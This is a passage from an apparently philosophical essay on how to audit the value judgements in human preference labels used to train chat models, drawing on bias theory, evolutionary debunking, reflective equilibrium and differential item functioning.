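Kelly doesn't think this makes accusations of bias empty. In *Bias Defended* (2024), he argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist pressure to doubt their beliefs when others disagree. If so, an auditor with sound values may be entitled to stand by them when a rater objects. That seems right about the auditor's own beliefs, but a developer who has to choose between the auditor and the rater still can't tell which of them is unbiased.

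### What would count as success for a value

Antony says that epistemic biases "pay their way, eventually, by facilitating empirical success". An animal that assumed light came from the wrong direction would misjudge holes and ledges. A scientist who wrongly favoured simple theories would make predictions that failed. Noticing these failures doesn't require an unbiased point of view, which is why her answer to the paradox is persuasive for factual beliefs.

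A comparable check is hard to find for the rater who thinks a little pain is justified if it produces a well-behaved dog. Suppose she smacks her dog and it becomes well behaved, as she expected. A neighbour who thinks it was wrong to train the dog this way may have expected the same result, so the dog's good behaviour is no evidence against the neighbour's view. A developer could look at how many people like using a chat model trained on her labels, but this would show only how many users share her values or don't mind them.

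Antony may never have meant her theory to cover the choice between values. Scheman (2013) understands her to hold that the methods of science generally lead to truth and so are useful to everyone, whatever they want. On this reading, the methods don't test whether people's ends are defensible, and making sure that people use them for defensible ends is a political task.

In the second half of her lecture, Antony applies the same pattern to ethics. Parents favour their own children, and children need this to flourish. She thinks such partiality is justifiable in a just society, where every parent is able to give it, and unjustifiable where a few rich families use it to keep what they have. She still judges a bias by how it works in its environment, but success now means flourishing and justice. Similarly, she expects social biases to mislead people where injustice has shaped the environment.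 To use either test, an auditor has to know which arrangements are unjust. Raters who disagree about whether it is unjust to train animals with pain will also disagree about whether a society that does so is a good place to acquire moral feelings.

One of Antony's examples could easily be a preference item. Someone asks why elite universities have so few women scientists and is told that most women value family over career. Antony thinks the generalization is probably true. But offered as an explanation, it suggests that women's preferences are fixed by nature and leaves out the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between family and career. A rater biased against such answers will reject some true sentences and save some readers from a false conclusion. Whether her bias leads to truth depends on which of these effects the auditor counts.

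### Neutral and varied interests

An auditor can apply one of Antony's safeguards without knowing the moral truth. Antony keeps the ideal of objectivity but takes it to mean neutrality about the outcome, so the people who conduct an inquiry should have nothing to gain from one result over another. For example, tobacco companies should not pay for research into smoking. Since complete neutrality is rare, she also wants inquirers to have varied interests, so that no group with a common interest controls the result. She adapts this idea from the philosopher Helen Longino, who wanted a diversity of beliefs rather than interests.

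This is good advice for anyone recruiting raters. A company that sells shock collars shouldn't label data on dog training, and anyone can identify its conflict of interest from its accounts. Varied interests can also cancel out. If two raters' interests raise their harm scores by 15 points and two other raters' interests lower theirs by 15, the average doesn't change. If three raters score 15 points too high and one scores 15 too low, the average rises by 7.5.

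An interest that all the raters share won't cancel out, however many raters there are. For example, everyone who rates the pet question is human. Neutrality doesn't make anyone accurate, as the coin toss showed earlier, and people with an interest can still be right. Puddifoot, in *Bias doesn't always undermine truth*, argues that motivated reasoning can lead people towards the truth. This is awkward for Antony, who judges other biases by their effects. She could fairly answer that wishes don't depend on the facts, so a wishful thinker is right only by accident. But someone whose parents beat her has a stake in questions about hitting children, and she may understand those questions better because of it.

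Someone also has to decide how varied the pool should be. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, reports an objection to Longino's version: racists and sexists in a minority could demand a hearing on the grounds that it would increase objectivity. A developer will probably want dog owners who disagree about smacking, but not people who enjoy hurting dogs. That seems reasonable, but the developer is using a value judgement to choose the people who are supposed to check value judgements.

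### Whether some people are better placed to judge

Defenders of feminist standpoint theory think that some people with a stake in a question are better placed to answer it. They start from the idea of situated knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock, which frustrates a thief and comforts its owner, and both are right about it. Standpoint theorists add that people with less power often notice things that others miss. In an example by Terri Elliot, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, one person approaches a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Less powerful people also tend to know both sides of a relationship. For example, the Māori had to learn English to get by under colonial rule, while the colonists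 didn't need to learn Māori.

Standpoint theorists define a standpoint as an understanding that people achieve together by reflecting on their situation and struggling to change it. They don't claim that being oppressed automatically makes anyone right.

An auditor could use this theory to decide whose labels should get more weight. Suppose a user asks a chat model how to get into a museum, and the answer describes only the front steps. Most raters think the answer is complete, but a rater who uses a wheelchair marks it down. Once she explains why, the others will probably agree with her, which would show her advantage by a test they accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparable case from archaeology. Researchers who paid attention to gender looked more closely at netting, basketry and skeletal remains, and their colleagues had to re-examine established hypotheses.

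Her advantage is less certain in judging whether the museum should spend its money on a ramp or on free tickets for schools. She knows better than most people how the steps affect her, which is relevant, but that doesn't necessarily make her better at weighing this burden against the children's loss. The auditor must also decide which group is marginalized. A religious minority and the gay people who grew up in it may both have a good claim to be, and they may give opposite labels to an answer about marriage.

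Critics have said that standpoint theory contradicts itself, because its defenders deny that any position is neutral yet rank some positions above others. *Bias Paradox* removes the contradiction by separating two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits what the person already believes, and objectively justified if that kind of justification tends to lead to truth. All subjective justification can then depend on a person's situation, while some situations still lead to truth more often than others. This seems correct, but the auditor still has to find out which situations those are.

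Rolin's own solution is more useful to the auditor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the paradox arises from the assumption that an impartial standard must rest on foundational beliefs that don't depend on anyone's social position. She drops this assumption and borrows the idea of a default entitlement from the philosopher Michael Williams. A default entitlement is a belief that people in a given context may rely on without proof unless someone gives a specific reason to doubt it. It can serve as a common standard even though it belongs to a particular time and place.

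The rater and her neighbour both take it for granted that it is wrong to hurt a dog for fun. If another rater prefers an answer that recommends doing so, the auditor can reject the label by a standard that everyone in the dispute accepts. Sextus would still ask what justifies the standard, but on Rolin's view nobody has to answer a doubt raised without a reason. This improves on the sceptic's position because it lets an audit of values reach some verdicts. Rolin's view helps less with the 130 rejected labels that their raters stood by. The rater who prefers the list has a specific reason for thinking that pain in training is different from pain for fun, so the auditor can't treat the opposite view as a default. A default can also be false, since in a society where nobody thought that animals' suffering mattered, everyone would be entitled to assume that it didn't.

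### Learning about values from experience

People sometimes discover that they were wrong about what is worth having. Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, takes this as evidence that values can be tested by living with their results. She imagines Diane, who enters politics full of ambition. Diane finds the backbiting dispiriting, feels compromised by raising money and gets no satisfaction from her victories. These feelings surprise her, and they count against her judgement that politics is a worthwhile career for her. Anderson thinks it would be crazy to tell Diane to ignore them.

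Anderson argues that feelings can serve as evidence because they meet the conditions that any evidence must meet. They represent the world as being a certain way. They can arise independently of the judgement they bear on, which is why Diane's feelings surprise her. They can also be checked against the facts. If an ally correctly points out that a victory that felt hollow changed the terms of the debate, Diane has a reason to discount her disappointment.

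Anderson's main case is a 1997 study of divorce by Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Some earlier researchers had approached divorce as a trauma and a loss. Stewart's team were feminists who thought it might also be an opportunity for growth, and they asked divorced people how they felt about the changes in their lives. Many of the women had lower incomes than before but were pleased with their finances because they now controlled their own money. Seventy per cent of the women said their personalities had improved.

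Anderson argues that values may guide an inquiry provided they don't fix its conclusion in advance, and that Stewart's team didn't simply find what they wanted to find, since they reported several results they didn't welcome. When they found that some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers, they analysed the data further and traced the problem to parents who were still fighting. They then decided to look just as hard at the results they liked. One of these was that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time. Closer analysis showed that this held for mothers who had worked before the divorce, while those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job.

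An auditor of preference labels can adopt both practices without an impartial standard. An auditor who rechecks only the labels they reject is like a researcher who questions only unwelcome results. Anderson criticizes the psychologist Judith Wallerstein for studying divorce through people in a clinical setting, where those who were coping badly would be over-represented. An auditor who drew all their items from users' complaints about cruelty would make the same mistake. Anderson calls such rigging bias in relation to a hypothesis. She distinguishes it from the selectiveness of every inquiry, which has to study some aspects of its object and leave out others.

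This kind of testing may not show whether a value judgement is true. Rolin's chapter reports Miriam Solomon's objection that researchers who test values empirically are testing how fruitful the values are for research, not whether they are morally correct. Bad values sometimes lead to good science. The objection is strong against part of Anderson's case, because she calls a value judgement fruitful if it leads researchers to a wider range of evidence bearing on a controversy, and a value could do that and still be wrong. It has less force against Diane's feelings, which bear directly on whether her career is worth pursuing. Clough (2020) defends a view close to Anderson's, on which political values are themselves beliefs that experience can support or undermine.

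Street's worry about contaminated tools also applies here. Diane's feelings are independent of her judgement about politics, but not of the evolutionary and social history that shaped her values generally. Someone who has learned to despise a group of people may feel disgust when he meets them and take it as confirmation. Anderson would tell him to check whether his disgust rests on false beliefs about them. Audrey Yap, another critic whom Rolin discusses, doubts that this will often work, because stereotypes and prejudiced value judgements can persist despite contrary evidence.

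The test works best when the person who makes the judgement also lives with the result. A developer could ask people which of two pieces of career advice they prefer, ask again a year after they have followed one, and treat a change of mind as evidence about the first label. The pet question is harder. The rater who preferred the list might train a dog that way and find that she can't bear to see it cower, which would be some evidence against her view. She might also see the fear, understand it and remain satisfied with her obedient dog. To call her satisfaction a mistake, the auditor has to hold that the dog's fear should matter more to her than it does, which is what she and her neighbour disagreed about.

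## The case for testing value judgements against one another

Street asked for a reason to trust our value judgements that doesn't rely on any of them, and Vavova objected that our senses would fail the same test. Anyone who sets aside everything they have learned through perception loses all of science, including the theory of evolution that Street's argument depends on. In practice, people test one sense while trusting the others. Someone who thinks she saw a dog behind a fence can listen for barking. An auditor might similarly rely on some value judgements to check the rest.

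### Vavova's dilemma

A general sceptic distrusts beliefs until they are shown to be trustworthy. Street and other debunkers, who try to discredit beliefs by explaining where they came from, say they have found evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. Vavova thinks they should therefore presume that beliefs are trustworthy until shown otherwise, and produce the evidence that these ones are mistaken.

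Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, explains what that evidence would have to include. Street's claim that evolution shaped our moral beliefs isn't enough to discredit them. Evolution also shaped our beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and those are mostly true, because false ones get people killed. Debunkers need a further premise, which Vavova calls Gap, that the true moral beliefs differ from the evolutionarily useful ones. She then asks whether debunkers will let us make any moral assumptions.

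Suppose debunkers won't let us rely on any of our moral views. Then, for all we know, morality could be about anything, even throwing ourselves off cliffs or having as many babies as possible. Most of us accept Gap, the claim that the true moral beliefs differ from the useful ones, because we hold particular moral views, for example that racial discrimination is wrong even if suspicion of strangers once helped people survive. Without these views, we can't tell whether Gap is true. Vavova compares this to guessing whether two sealed boxes hold the same sort of thing without knowing anything about either. In that case, debunkers have no evidence that we are mistaken.

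Suppose they allow a few assumptions, such as that pain is bad and survival is generally good. We can then accept Gap and still start correcting ourselves. Evolution led us to the truth on those points, as Parfit replied to Street, and we can use those truths to look for mistakes elsewhere. For example, someone who thinks that pain is bad whoever feels it has a reason to question an evolved indifference to the pain of outsiders.

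Vavova claims to have shown only that evolution gives us no good reason to abandon our moral beliefs, not that those beliefs are true. She also admits that relying on the beliefs under suspicion can look like cheating. If an optometrist suspects that you are colour-blind, you can't reassure her by pointing at a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to you.

### The debunkers' answers

*Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2024) defends the debunkers with a theory called calibrationism. It holds that you should give up beliefs when you have good evidence that the way you formed them is unreliable, and that you should judge your reliability without using those beliefs. Someone who learns that a drug has impaired her mathematical reasoning can still rely on what she knows about drugs, but not on her mathematical intuitions. Otherwise, as Koon points out, an astrologer could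 answer her critics by saying that she had read in the stars that horoscopes are reliable.

Koon mainly argues against a principle behind Vavova's dilemma, that we can't discover that we are unreliable about a subject without knowing or assuming something about it. In one counterexample, a boy, Luke, was born with a disease that makes him insensitive to moral considerations. He hears the word "morality" in a television crime drama and asks his mother whether he is a reliable judge of it, and she says no. Luke now has good evidence that his moral judgements are unreliable, though he has no idea what morality is about.

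Luke's mother knows something about morality, so Vavova could restate the principle to allow for testimony. Koon therefore adds cases in which nobody needs to know anything about morality. In one, we learn that aliens picked our moral instincts at random and implanted them in us at birth. Vavova had considered a similar case, in which someone tries to find out who the nineteenth American president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. She argues that we distrust this method only because we already know something about presidents, namely that nothing makes the right name more likely to be drawn. Koon replies that the structure of such a game can be enough reason for distrust. If each pocket of a roulette wheel stands for a different set of beliefs, and the sets largely contradict one another, most of them must contain many falsehoods, whatever the truth is.

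Koon seems right about this, and preference labels provide a simple example. If each pair of answers had one better answer and raters chose by tossing a coin, an auditor could know without any view about dogs that about half the labels were wrong.

Showing that evolution resembles a coin toss is harder. Koon points out that chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are far more violent. According to the primatologist Richard Wrangham, they diverged because chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos, on the other bank of the Congo, did not. If such a small difference in circumstances had such large effects, our own moral instincts could easily have turned out differently. But Koon makes an exception for a few instincts that natural selection would favour almost anywhere, such as seeing one's own pain as bad and loving one's children.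 These are close to the assumptions that Vavova wants to keep, so the comparison with roulette does little to undermine her starting point.

Koon's second argument, which does apply to these instincts, is that selection favoured them because they helped our ancestors cooperate, not because they were true. Someone with no view about morality might reply that what helps people cooperate could also be what is right. Koon answers that suspending judgement leaves this possibility open but gives it no more weight than any other specific account of morality. This answer requires a way to spread one's confidence over every possible morality without favouring any, and it is controversial whether one exists.

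Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, offers debunkers another reply. They needn't assert Gap themselves, because moral realists already believe it and debunkers only have to show that realists undermine their own position. That is fair, but if debunkers may use the realist's belief in Gap, the realist may presumably use her belief that pain is bad, and then she can start correcting herself as Vavova describes. Katzke also suggests that debunkers could accept Gap as constructivists, since Street's argument doesn't threaten moral truth as constructivists understand it.

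Even if Koon is right, an auditor still wouldn't know which labels are mistaken. Koon imagines Eric, who learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his reasoning about what people ought to do or believe. Koon thinks Eric should suspend judgement about all such questions, including whether he should suspend judgement. An auditor in Eric's position could neither accept nor reject the label of the rater who preferred the list of ways to discipline a pet.

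### Circular support and the fuel gauge

An auditor who uses some value judgements to test others faces the charge of circularity. The American philosopher William Alston named this type of circularity in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose Alston wants to check your belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. He can look for himself or set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photographs. If he checks a large sample of such beliefs and finds that 97 per cent are true, he might conclude that the senses are reliable. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. But he had to trust the senses to establish those premises, and he calls this epistemic circularity.

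Alston thought that an argument of this kind could still justify its conclusion if the senses are reliable and we don't have to establish their reliability before using them. He also saw that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence, so it doesn't help us decide which sources to trust. According to *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), he remained divided on the subject. Bondy argues in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* that the premises of such arguments pass no justification on to the conclusion.

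The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject illustrates the problem with a case by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has never had any evidence that it is accurate. One day she sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone thinks something is wrong with it.

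Suppose Roxanne records 50 readings. Since she learns the level of the tank only from the gauge, she is certain to record 50 matches between the two whether the gauge is accurate or broken, so the matches should not change her confidence in it. She would do better to put 20 litres into an empty tank and watch the needle, though she would then have to trust the meter on the pump. If an accurate gauge has a 95 per cent chance of giving the right reading and a broken one has a 10 per cent chance, a single right reading multiplies the odds that the gauge is accurate by 9.5.

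The philosopher Michael Bergmann calls circularity malignant if the person already doubts the source, or ought to, and benign otherwise. Consulting the source again can't remove such a doubt. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made a similar point when he called it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. By Bergmann's test, the circularity in many audits of values is malignant, because companies commission them when they doubt the labels, and the raters may doubt the auditor. But the test doesn't explain why Roxanne's 50 readings are worthless, since she never doubted the gauge.

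When a source is used to check itself, it is useful to ask whether the check could have counted against it. According to *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, it is dogmatic to trust a witness only because he calls himself reliable, but it can be legitimate to judge him by a large body of his testimony. For example, if he says a car stayed in the garage all night and later says it passed him at two in the morning, his own words show that he has made a mistake. In *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014), Barnett also argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to evaluate itself.

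An auditor who scores her own labels against her own verdicts is in Roxanne's position, because she will get a perfect score whether her values are good or bad. An auditor who compares a rater's label with the rater's other value judgements is more like a lawyer cross-examining a witness. If she finds a conflict, at least one of the judgements is wrong. Koon notes that logical inconsistency can show that someone is unreliable about a subject without our having to assume anything about that subject.

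This kind of audit is still weaker than checking sight against hearing. Eyes and ears work by different physical processes, so an illusion that fools one often doesn't fool the other. Debunkers say we have no second faculty for checking moral judgements, and Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, makes this a separate premise of the argument. If that is right, a conflict between two value judgements is good evidence of a mistake, but agreement between them is much weaker evidence that both are true, because the same bias may have produced them.

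### Reflective equilibrium as an audit procedure

Philosophers already have a method for such conflicts, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in the 1970s. Nelson Goodman had earlier described something similar for the rules of logic. A person starts with her judgements about particular cases and with general principles that seem to explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, she revises whichever she finds less credible after thinking it over, and she continues until they all fit together. Either can be revised, so neither is a fixed standard for the other.

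Suppose the rater who preferred the list accepts the principle that an answer about training is worse than another if it alone recommends causing an animal pain that the training doesn't require. Three of her other labels fit this principle. She preferred an answer suggesting a scratching post to one suggesting that the owner hit the cat, patience with a nervous horse to a whip, and rewards for a barking dog to an electric collar. Her label on the pet question doesn't fit it, assuming that owners can train dogs equally well without smacking them.

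She now has several options:

- She can withdraw the label and prefer the answer that rejects physical discipline.
- She can dispute the factual assumption. If she thinks that some dogs learn only from a smack, the auditor can show her the evidence from animal behaviourists.
- She can add an exception to the principle, for instance for brief, mild pain. But a weak electric collar also causes brief, mild pain, so she may then have to change that label.
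- She can look for a relevant difference between the cases. Perhaps a smack comes from someone the dog knows, and she thinks this matters. The auditor can ask whether she would say the same about the cat.
- She can abandon the principle and treat each case separately, but then her three other labels lose the explanation she gave for them.

Logic rules out keeping everything as it is, but which part she should change depends on how credible she finds each one. We can represent that credibility with probabilities. Suppose she starts with a probability of one third that the principle is true. If it is true, the kinder answer is certain to be better in each of the three cases that fit, and if it is false, assume the chance is one half in each case. Taking the three labels as correct then multiplies the odds on the principle by $2^3 = 8$, from 1:2 to 4:1, which raises her probability to 0.8.

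Before she notices the conflict, suppose her confidence that the pet label is right is 0.6, and treat this as independent of her confidence in the principle. The two can't both be right, which rules out a combination with a probability of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Of the remaining 0.52, the principle is right and the label wrong in $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. Her new confidence in the principle is $0.32/0.52$, or about 0.62. Her confidence in the label falls to $0.12/0.52$, or about 0.23. The result changes if she was surer of the label:

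| Confidence in the label before | Confidence in the principle after | Confidence in the label after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

In the last row, the conflict is mainly a reason to doubt the principle. An auditor who automatically treats the label that doesn't fit as the mistake assumes that the rater's other judgements deserve more trust.

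This procedure can help with the 130 rejected labels whose raters had read the answers properly and knew the facts. Suppose the auditor finds that 50 of them conflict with principles or other labels that the same raters accept, and that no judgement appears in more than one conflict. The raters must then have made at least 50 mistakes. Some of these may be in the principles or the other labels, so the auditor can't conclude that 50 of the 130 labels are wrong. But each of these raters now has a reason to reconsider their judgements, and that reason doesn't depend on the auditor's opinion about dogs.

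### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, objected in 1979 that making beliefs fit together gives no reason to think they are true unless some of them were credible, and not just believed, to begin with. Vavova quotes the neuroscientist and philosopher Joshua Greene's phrase for a similar worry, "garbage in, garbage out".

The calculation above illustrates Brandt's point. Suppose a rater thinks that writing in a regional dialect makes an answer worse, and has marked down three good answers for that reason. If she starts with a confidence of one third in this principle and takes the three labels as correct, her confidence rises to 0.8, as before. In a fourth label, she preferred an answer in dialect because it gave better advice. When she notices that this label conflicts with her principle, the procedure lowers her confidence in the label from 0.6 to 0.23, even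 though it is the only fair one of the four.

Thomas Kelly, whose account of bias the previous section described, pressed the objection further with Sarah McGrath in 2010. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are sometimes required to kill at random. She could bring her other beliefs into line with it, reach reflective equilibrium and still be unreasonable. Defenders of the method could require people to start only from judgements that are reasonable to hold. But then the main task is deciding which judgements are reasonable, and the method doesn't explain how to do that.

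The best reply is to widen the set of beliefs that have to fit together. Norman Daniels, a defender of Rawls, argued that moral judgements and principles should also fit a person's background theories, including what she believes about people and society. The rater who dislikes dialect probably believes that the quality of advice depends on what it recommends, not on where the adviser grew up. The auditor can show her two answers that give the same advice, one in dialect and one in standard English. If she rates the dialect answer lower, her verdict conflicts with beliefs she held before the audit.

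Vavova gives a real example of this kind. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people favoured job applicants with stereotypically white names over those with stereotypically black names when their CVs were otherwise identical. Most employers accept that a name is irrelevant to how well someone will do a job, so this pattern gives them reason to distrust their judgements of CVs. They can see that something is wrong without a theory of justice or an account of how the prejudice evolved.

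This reply works for people whose prejudices conflict with other things they believe, which seems to be common, but not for someone whose whole outlook is cruel. Katzke discusses one of Street's examples, an imaginary Caligula who enjoys torturing people and whose values are perfectly consistent. Street accepts that, on her constructivist view, he has most reason to torture. A realist can say that he is wrong, but can't expect him to find out by comparing his values with one another. Brandt's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats coherence as proof of truth, but has less force against an auditor who uses incoherence as a sign of error. An inconsistent set of judgements contains a mistake whatever values the person started with.

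Observation has a similar weakness, since someone whose instruments all shared a fault would also build a coherent but false picture. However, false beliefs about the physical world eventually lead to failed predictions, and false values probably need not fail in any comparable way.

### Local and global audits

A local audit holds some value judgements fixed and tests others against them. A global audit would test every value judgement at once, without relying on any. Vavova's dilemma suggests that only a local audit can identify mistakes. Her rule of thumb is that more ambitious debunking arguments are likely to be weaker, because they leave people with fewer beliefs for recognizing an error.

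She illustrates this with three disagreements about abortion. You and Anne agree about every other moral and political question. You disagree with Beth about many other things as well. You disagree with Clarisse about every moral question, because she is a psychopath. Anne's opinion gives you the most reason to think again, since you have good grounds for respecting her judgement, and Clarisse's gives you the least. In the same way, an auditor who rejects a rater's label about smacking dogs should be more worried if the rater shares her views on cats, horses and children than if the rater disagrees with her about everything.

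Koon's most persuasive example is also fairly local. In the 2021 paper, Koon imagines a planet whose inhabitants' science and ethics are much like ours, except that they feel obliged never to enter certain forests. Visitors from Earth suggest that radioactive thorium once lay under these forests and damaged the inhabitants' eggs and sperm, so natural selection favoured those who stayed away. The thorium has since decayed into lead. Koon thinks the inhabitants should stop believing that the forests are forbidden, and this seems right. But they can reach this conclusion while keeping the rest of their ethics, including whatever it implies about needlessly restricting people's lives. Saying that we should give up all our moral beliefs because of how they evolved is a much larger step.

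An auditor could run several local audits in turn. She might use judgements about cruelty to test labels about dogs, and then use judgements about dogs to test a principle about cruelty. She would eventually test every judgement, but this wouldn't amount to a global audit. If all her judgements gave animals' suffering too little weight, they could agree in every round and the mistake would remain.

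The view that value judgements can test one another therefore supports local audits and conditional findings. The auditor of the pet question can report that the rater's label is wrong if it is wrong to cause an animal pain that training doesn't require, and if owners can train dogs as well without smacking them. If the rater accepts both conditions, she has reason to withdraw the label. If she rejects the principle about pain and nothing else she believes supports it, the auditor can still think she is mistaken, but has found nothing in her own judgements to show it.

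## The case for auditing against a stated standard instead of the truth

The rater who rejects the principle about animals' pain may have consistent values, in which case an auditor can't use them to show that her label is wrong. Someone still has to decide whether to train a model on that label. Some researchers think this decision doesn't require knowing the moral truth. They think the auditor should check whether the label meets an openly chosen standard, which could be the rater's own values, a written rule, or a fair procedure for collecting and combining labels.

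Suppose a developer's guidelines tell raters to reject any answer that recommends hitting an animal. In the audit of 1,000 labels described earlier, raters stood by 130 labels that the auditor had rejected. If 90 of those labels favour an answer that recommends hitting an animal, the auditor can report 90 violations of the guideline, and even a rater who thinks the guideline is wrong can agree that she broke it.

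### Whether labels record what raters value

A label has fidelity if it records what its rater values, whether or not she is right to value it. An auditor can't observe her values directly, and her answers to questions about them may also be careless or confused.

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. They normally validated a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, a separate measure of what they wanted to know. For example, an employer could check whether people who did well at arranging blocks turned out to be good workers. But traits such as hidden hostility had no criterion that everyone accepted. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out a method for these cases. They call the trait a construct, an attribute that people are assumed to have and that affects their test performance. The investigator works out what the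 construct should and shouldn't be related to, and checks as many of these predictions as possible. The more of them hold, the better the case that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the construct.

In one of their examples, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together these results support the anxiety interpretation, though none of them is conclusive alone.

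An auditor could examine the pet label in the same way. Suppose the rater seems to value an obedient dog more than sparing it a little pain. If she does, she should make similar choices about cats and horses, and object once the pain becomes severe. She should also still prefer the list when the auditor rewords the question or makes the list the shorter answer. If she stops preferring it once it is shorter, her label recorded a preference for long answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for similar signs in preference data. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and under rewording, match what the person does, and fit her related attitudes.

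Correlations can also set rough limits on how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from the construct. Suppose harm scores correlate at 0.40 with answer length, which the developer considers irrelevant to harm. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16 per cent of the consistent variation in the scores has nothing to do with harm. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with how worried the raters sound when they discuss the answers, at least 36 per cent of that variation reflects their concern, and the true share lies between 36 and 84 per cent. Cronbach and Meehl do this calculation with the same figures for a test of creativity, but they call the lower limit tentative because both measures may share some irrelevant influence.

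They also describe how a measure can become more reliable than the judgements it was first based on. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold. The readings then proved more regular than that sense, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Measures of what raters value could improve in a similar way, because their predictions can be tested against behaviour. It is much harder to see how a measure of what is right could do so, because false values needn't lead to failed predictions.

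The method works only among people who share a theory of the construct. Suppose one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another also counts repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggression will convince the first that it doesn't. Raters and developers can disagree in the same way about what counts as "helpful".

### How "helpful" can mean different things

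A man writes that his old dog has stopped eating. One answer lists the likely causes and explains when to see a vet. The other tells him how hard this must be and that he has clearly looked after the dog well. Raters who take "helpful" to mean informative will choose the list of causes, and those who take it to mean emotionally supportive will choose the sympathy.

Asking the raters again won't reveal such different readings, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential item functioning. An item is a single question on a test or rating form. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, define the term as a difference in how two groups respond to an item when they are at the same level of whatever the item should measure. For example, a mathematics question may be at fault if pupils who know the same amount of mathematics get different results depending on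 their first language, but not if pupils at one school get it wrong more often because they know less mathematics.

With preference data, the item measures a quality of the answer instead of an ability of the person. Suppose the developer meant "helpful" to mean informative, and raters also record whether each answer is accurate and covers the main points. Those other questions place each answer on a scale of informativeness, $\theta$. The chance that a rater in group $g$ calls the answer helpful is then

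$$P_g(\text{helpful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_g\theta + d_g)}}$$

Here $d_g$ is how readily the group uses the word in general, and $a_g$ is how closely its use of the word follows informativeness. Let $d_g$ be 0 for both groups, and let $a_g$ be 2 for raters who read "helpful" as informative and 0.5 for those who read it as supportive:

| How informative the answer is | Called helpful by "informative" readers | Called helpful by "supportive" readers |
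|---|---|---|
| Low ($\theta = -1$) | 12% | 38% |
| Middle ($\theta = 0$) | 50% | 50% |
| High ($\theta = 1$) | 88% | 62% |

If there are equally many answers at each level, both groups call half of them helpful, and an auditor comparing overall rates would find no difference. The difference appears only when the auditor compares the groups' labels on equally informative answers. Wallin and Huang call it non-uniform because its size depends on the level. If one group had been stricter about calling answers helpful at every level, $d_g$ would differ between the groups instead of $a_g$, and the difference would be uniform.

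The developer needs to know whether raters disagree about values or about what a word means. In the first case, it might make sense to train separate models for different users, while in the second the developer should rewrite the question.

However, these tests can place answers on the scale only if the auditor assumes that some items, called anchors, work the same way for both groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, three of which work identically for two groups. The other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. An analyst who wrongly chooses the last item as the anchor will find differences of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, which makes the three sound items look faulty and the worst item look sound. The correct and incorrect analyses fit the responses equally well, because the incorrect one offsets its errors by raising one group's average on the trait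 by 0.8.

The analyst could instead choose the description with the smallest sum of absolute differences. This gives the right result here because most of the items are sound, but it can fail if most of them favour the same group. From the responses, the analyst can tell that two items work differently relative to each other, but not which one is at fault. The auditor who disagreed with 200 labels faced the same difficulty and had to assume something about her own errors. Wallin and Huang add that a flagged item isn't necessarily unfair, and that someone has to examine its content.

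Researchers have found such differences among people who rate hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that response patterns varied with raters' age and personality, although these patterns don't directly show how raters' beliefs about hate speech differ. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared people with nine language models on a ten-item form. A scale built only from the models' ratings ranked the comments in nearly the same order as one built from people's ratings (correlation 0.92). But the models seemed to set a much higher bar for saying that a comment dehumanized people or supported violence or genocide. A developer who replaced people with these models would get a similar ranking, but the labels for the worst comments would mean something different.

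A dataset that contains only one choice per pair of answers has no other items to serve as anchors. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method for single-item forms, but recommends it only when a longer form isn't available. The method can't distinguish a group whose responses are more scattered from one whose responses follow the trait less closely. This would be a serious weakness in the "helpful" example, where the two groups differ in how closely their responses follow the trait.

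### Labels checked against a written rule

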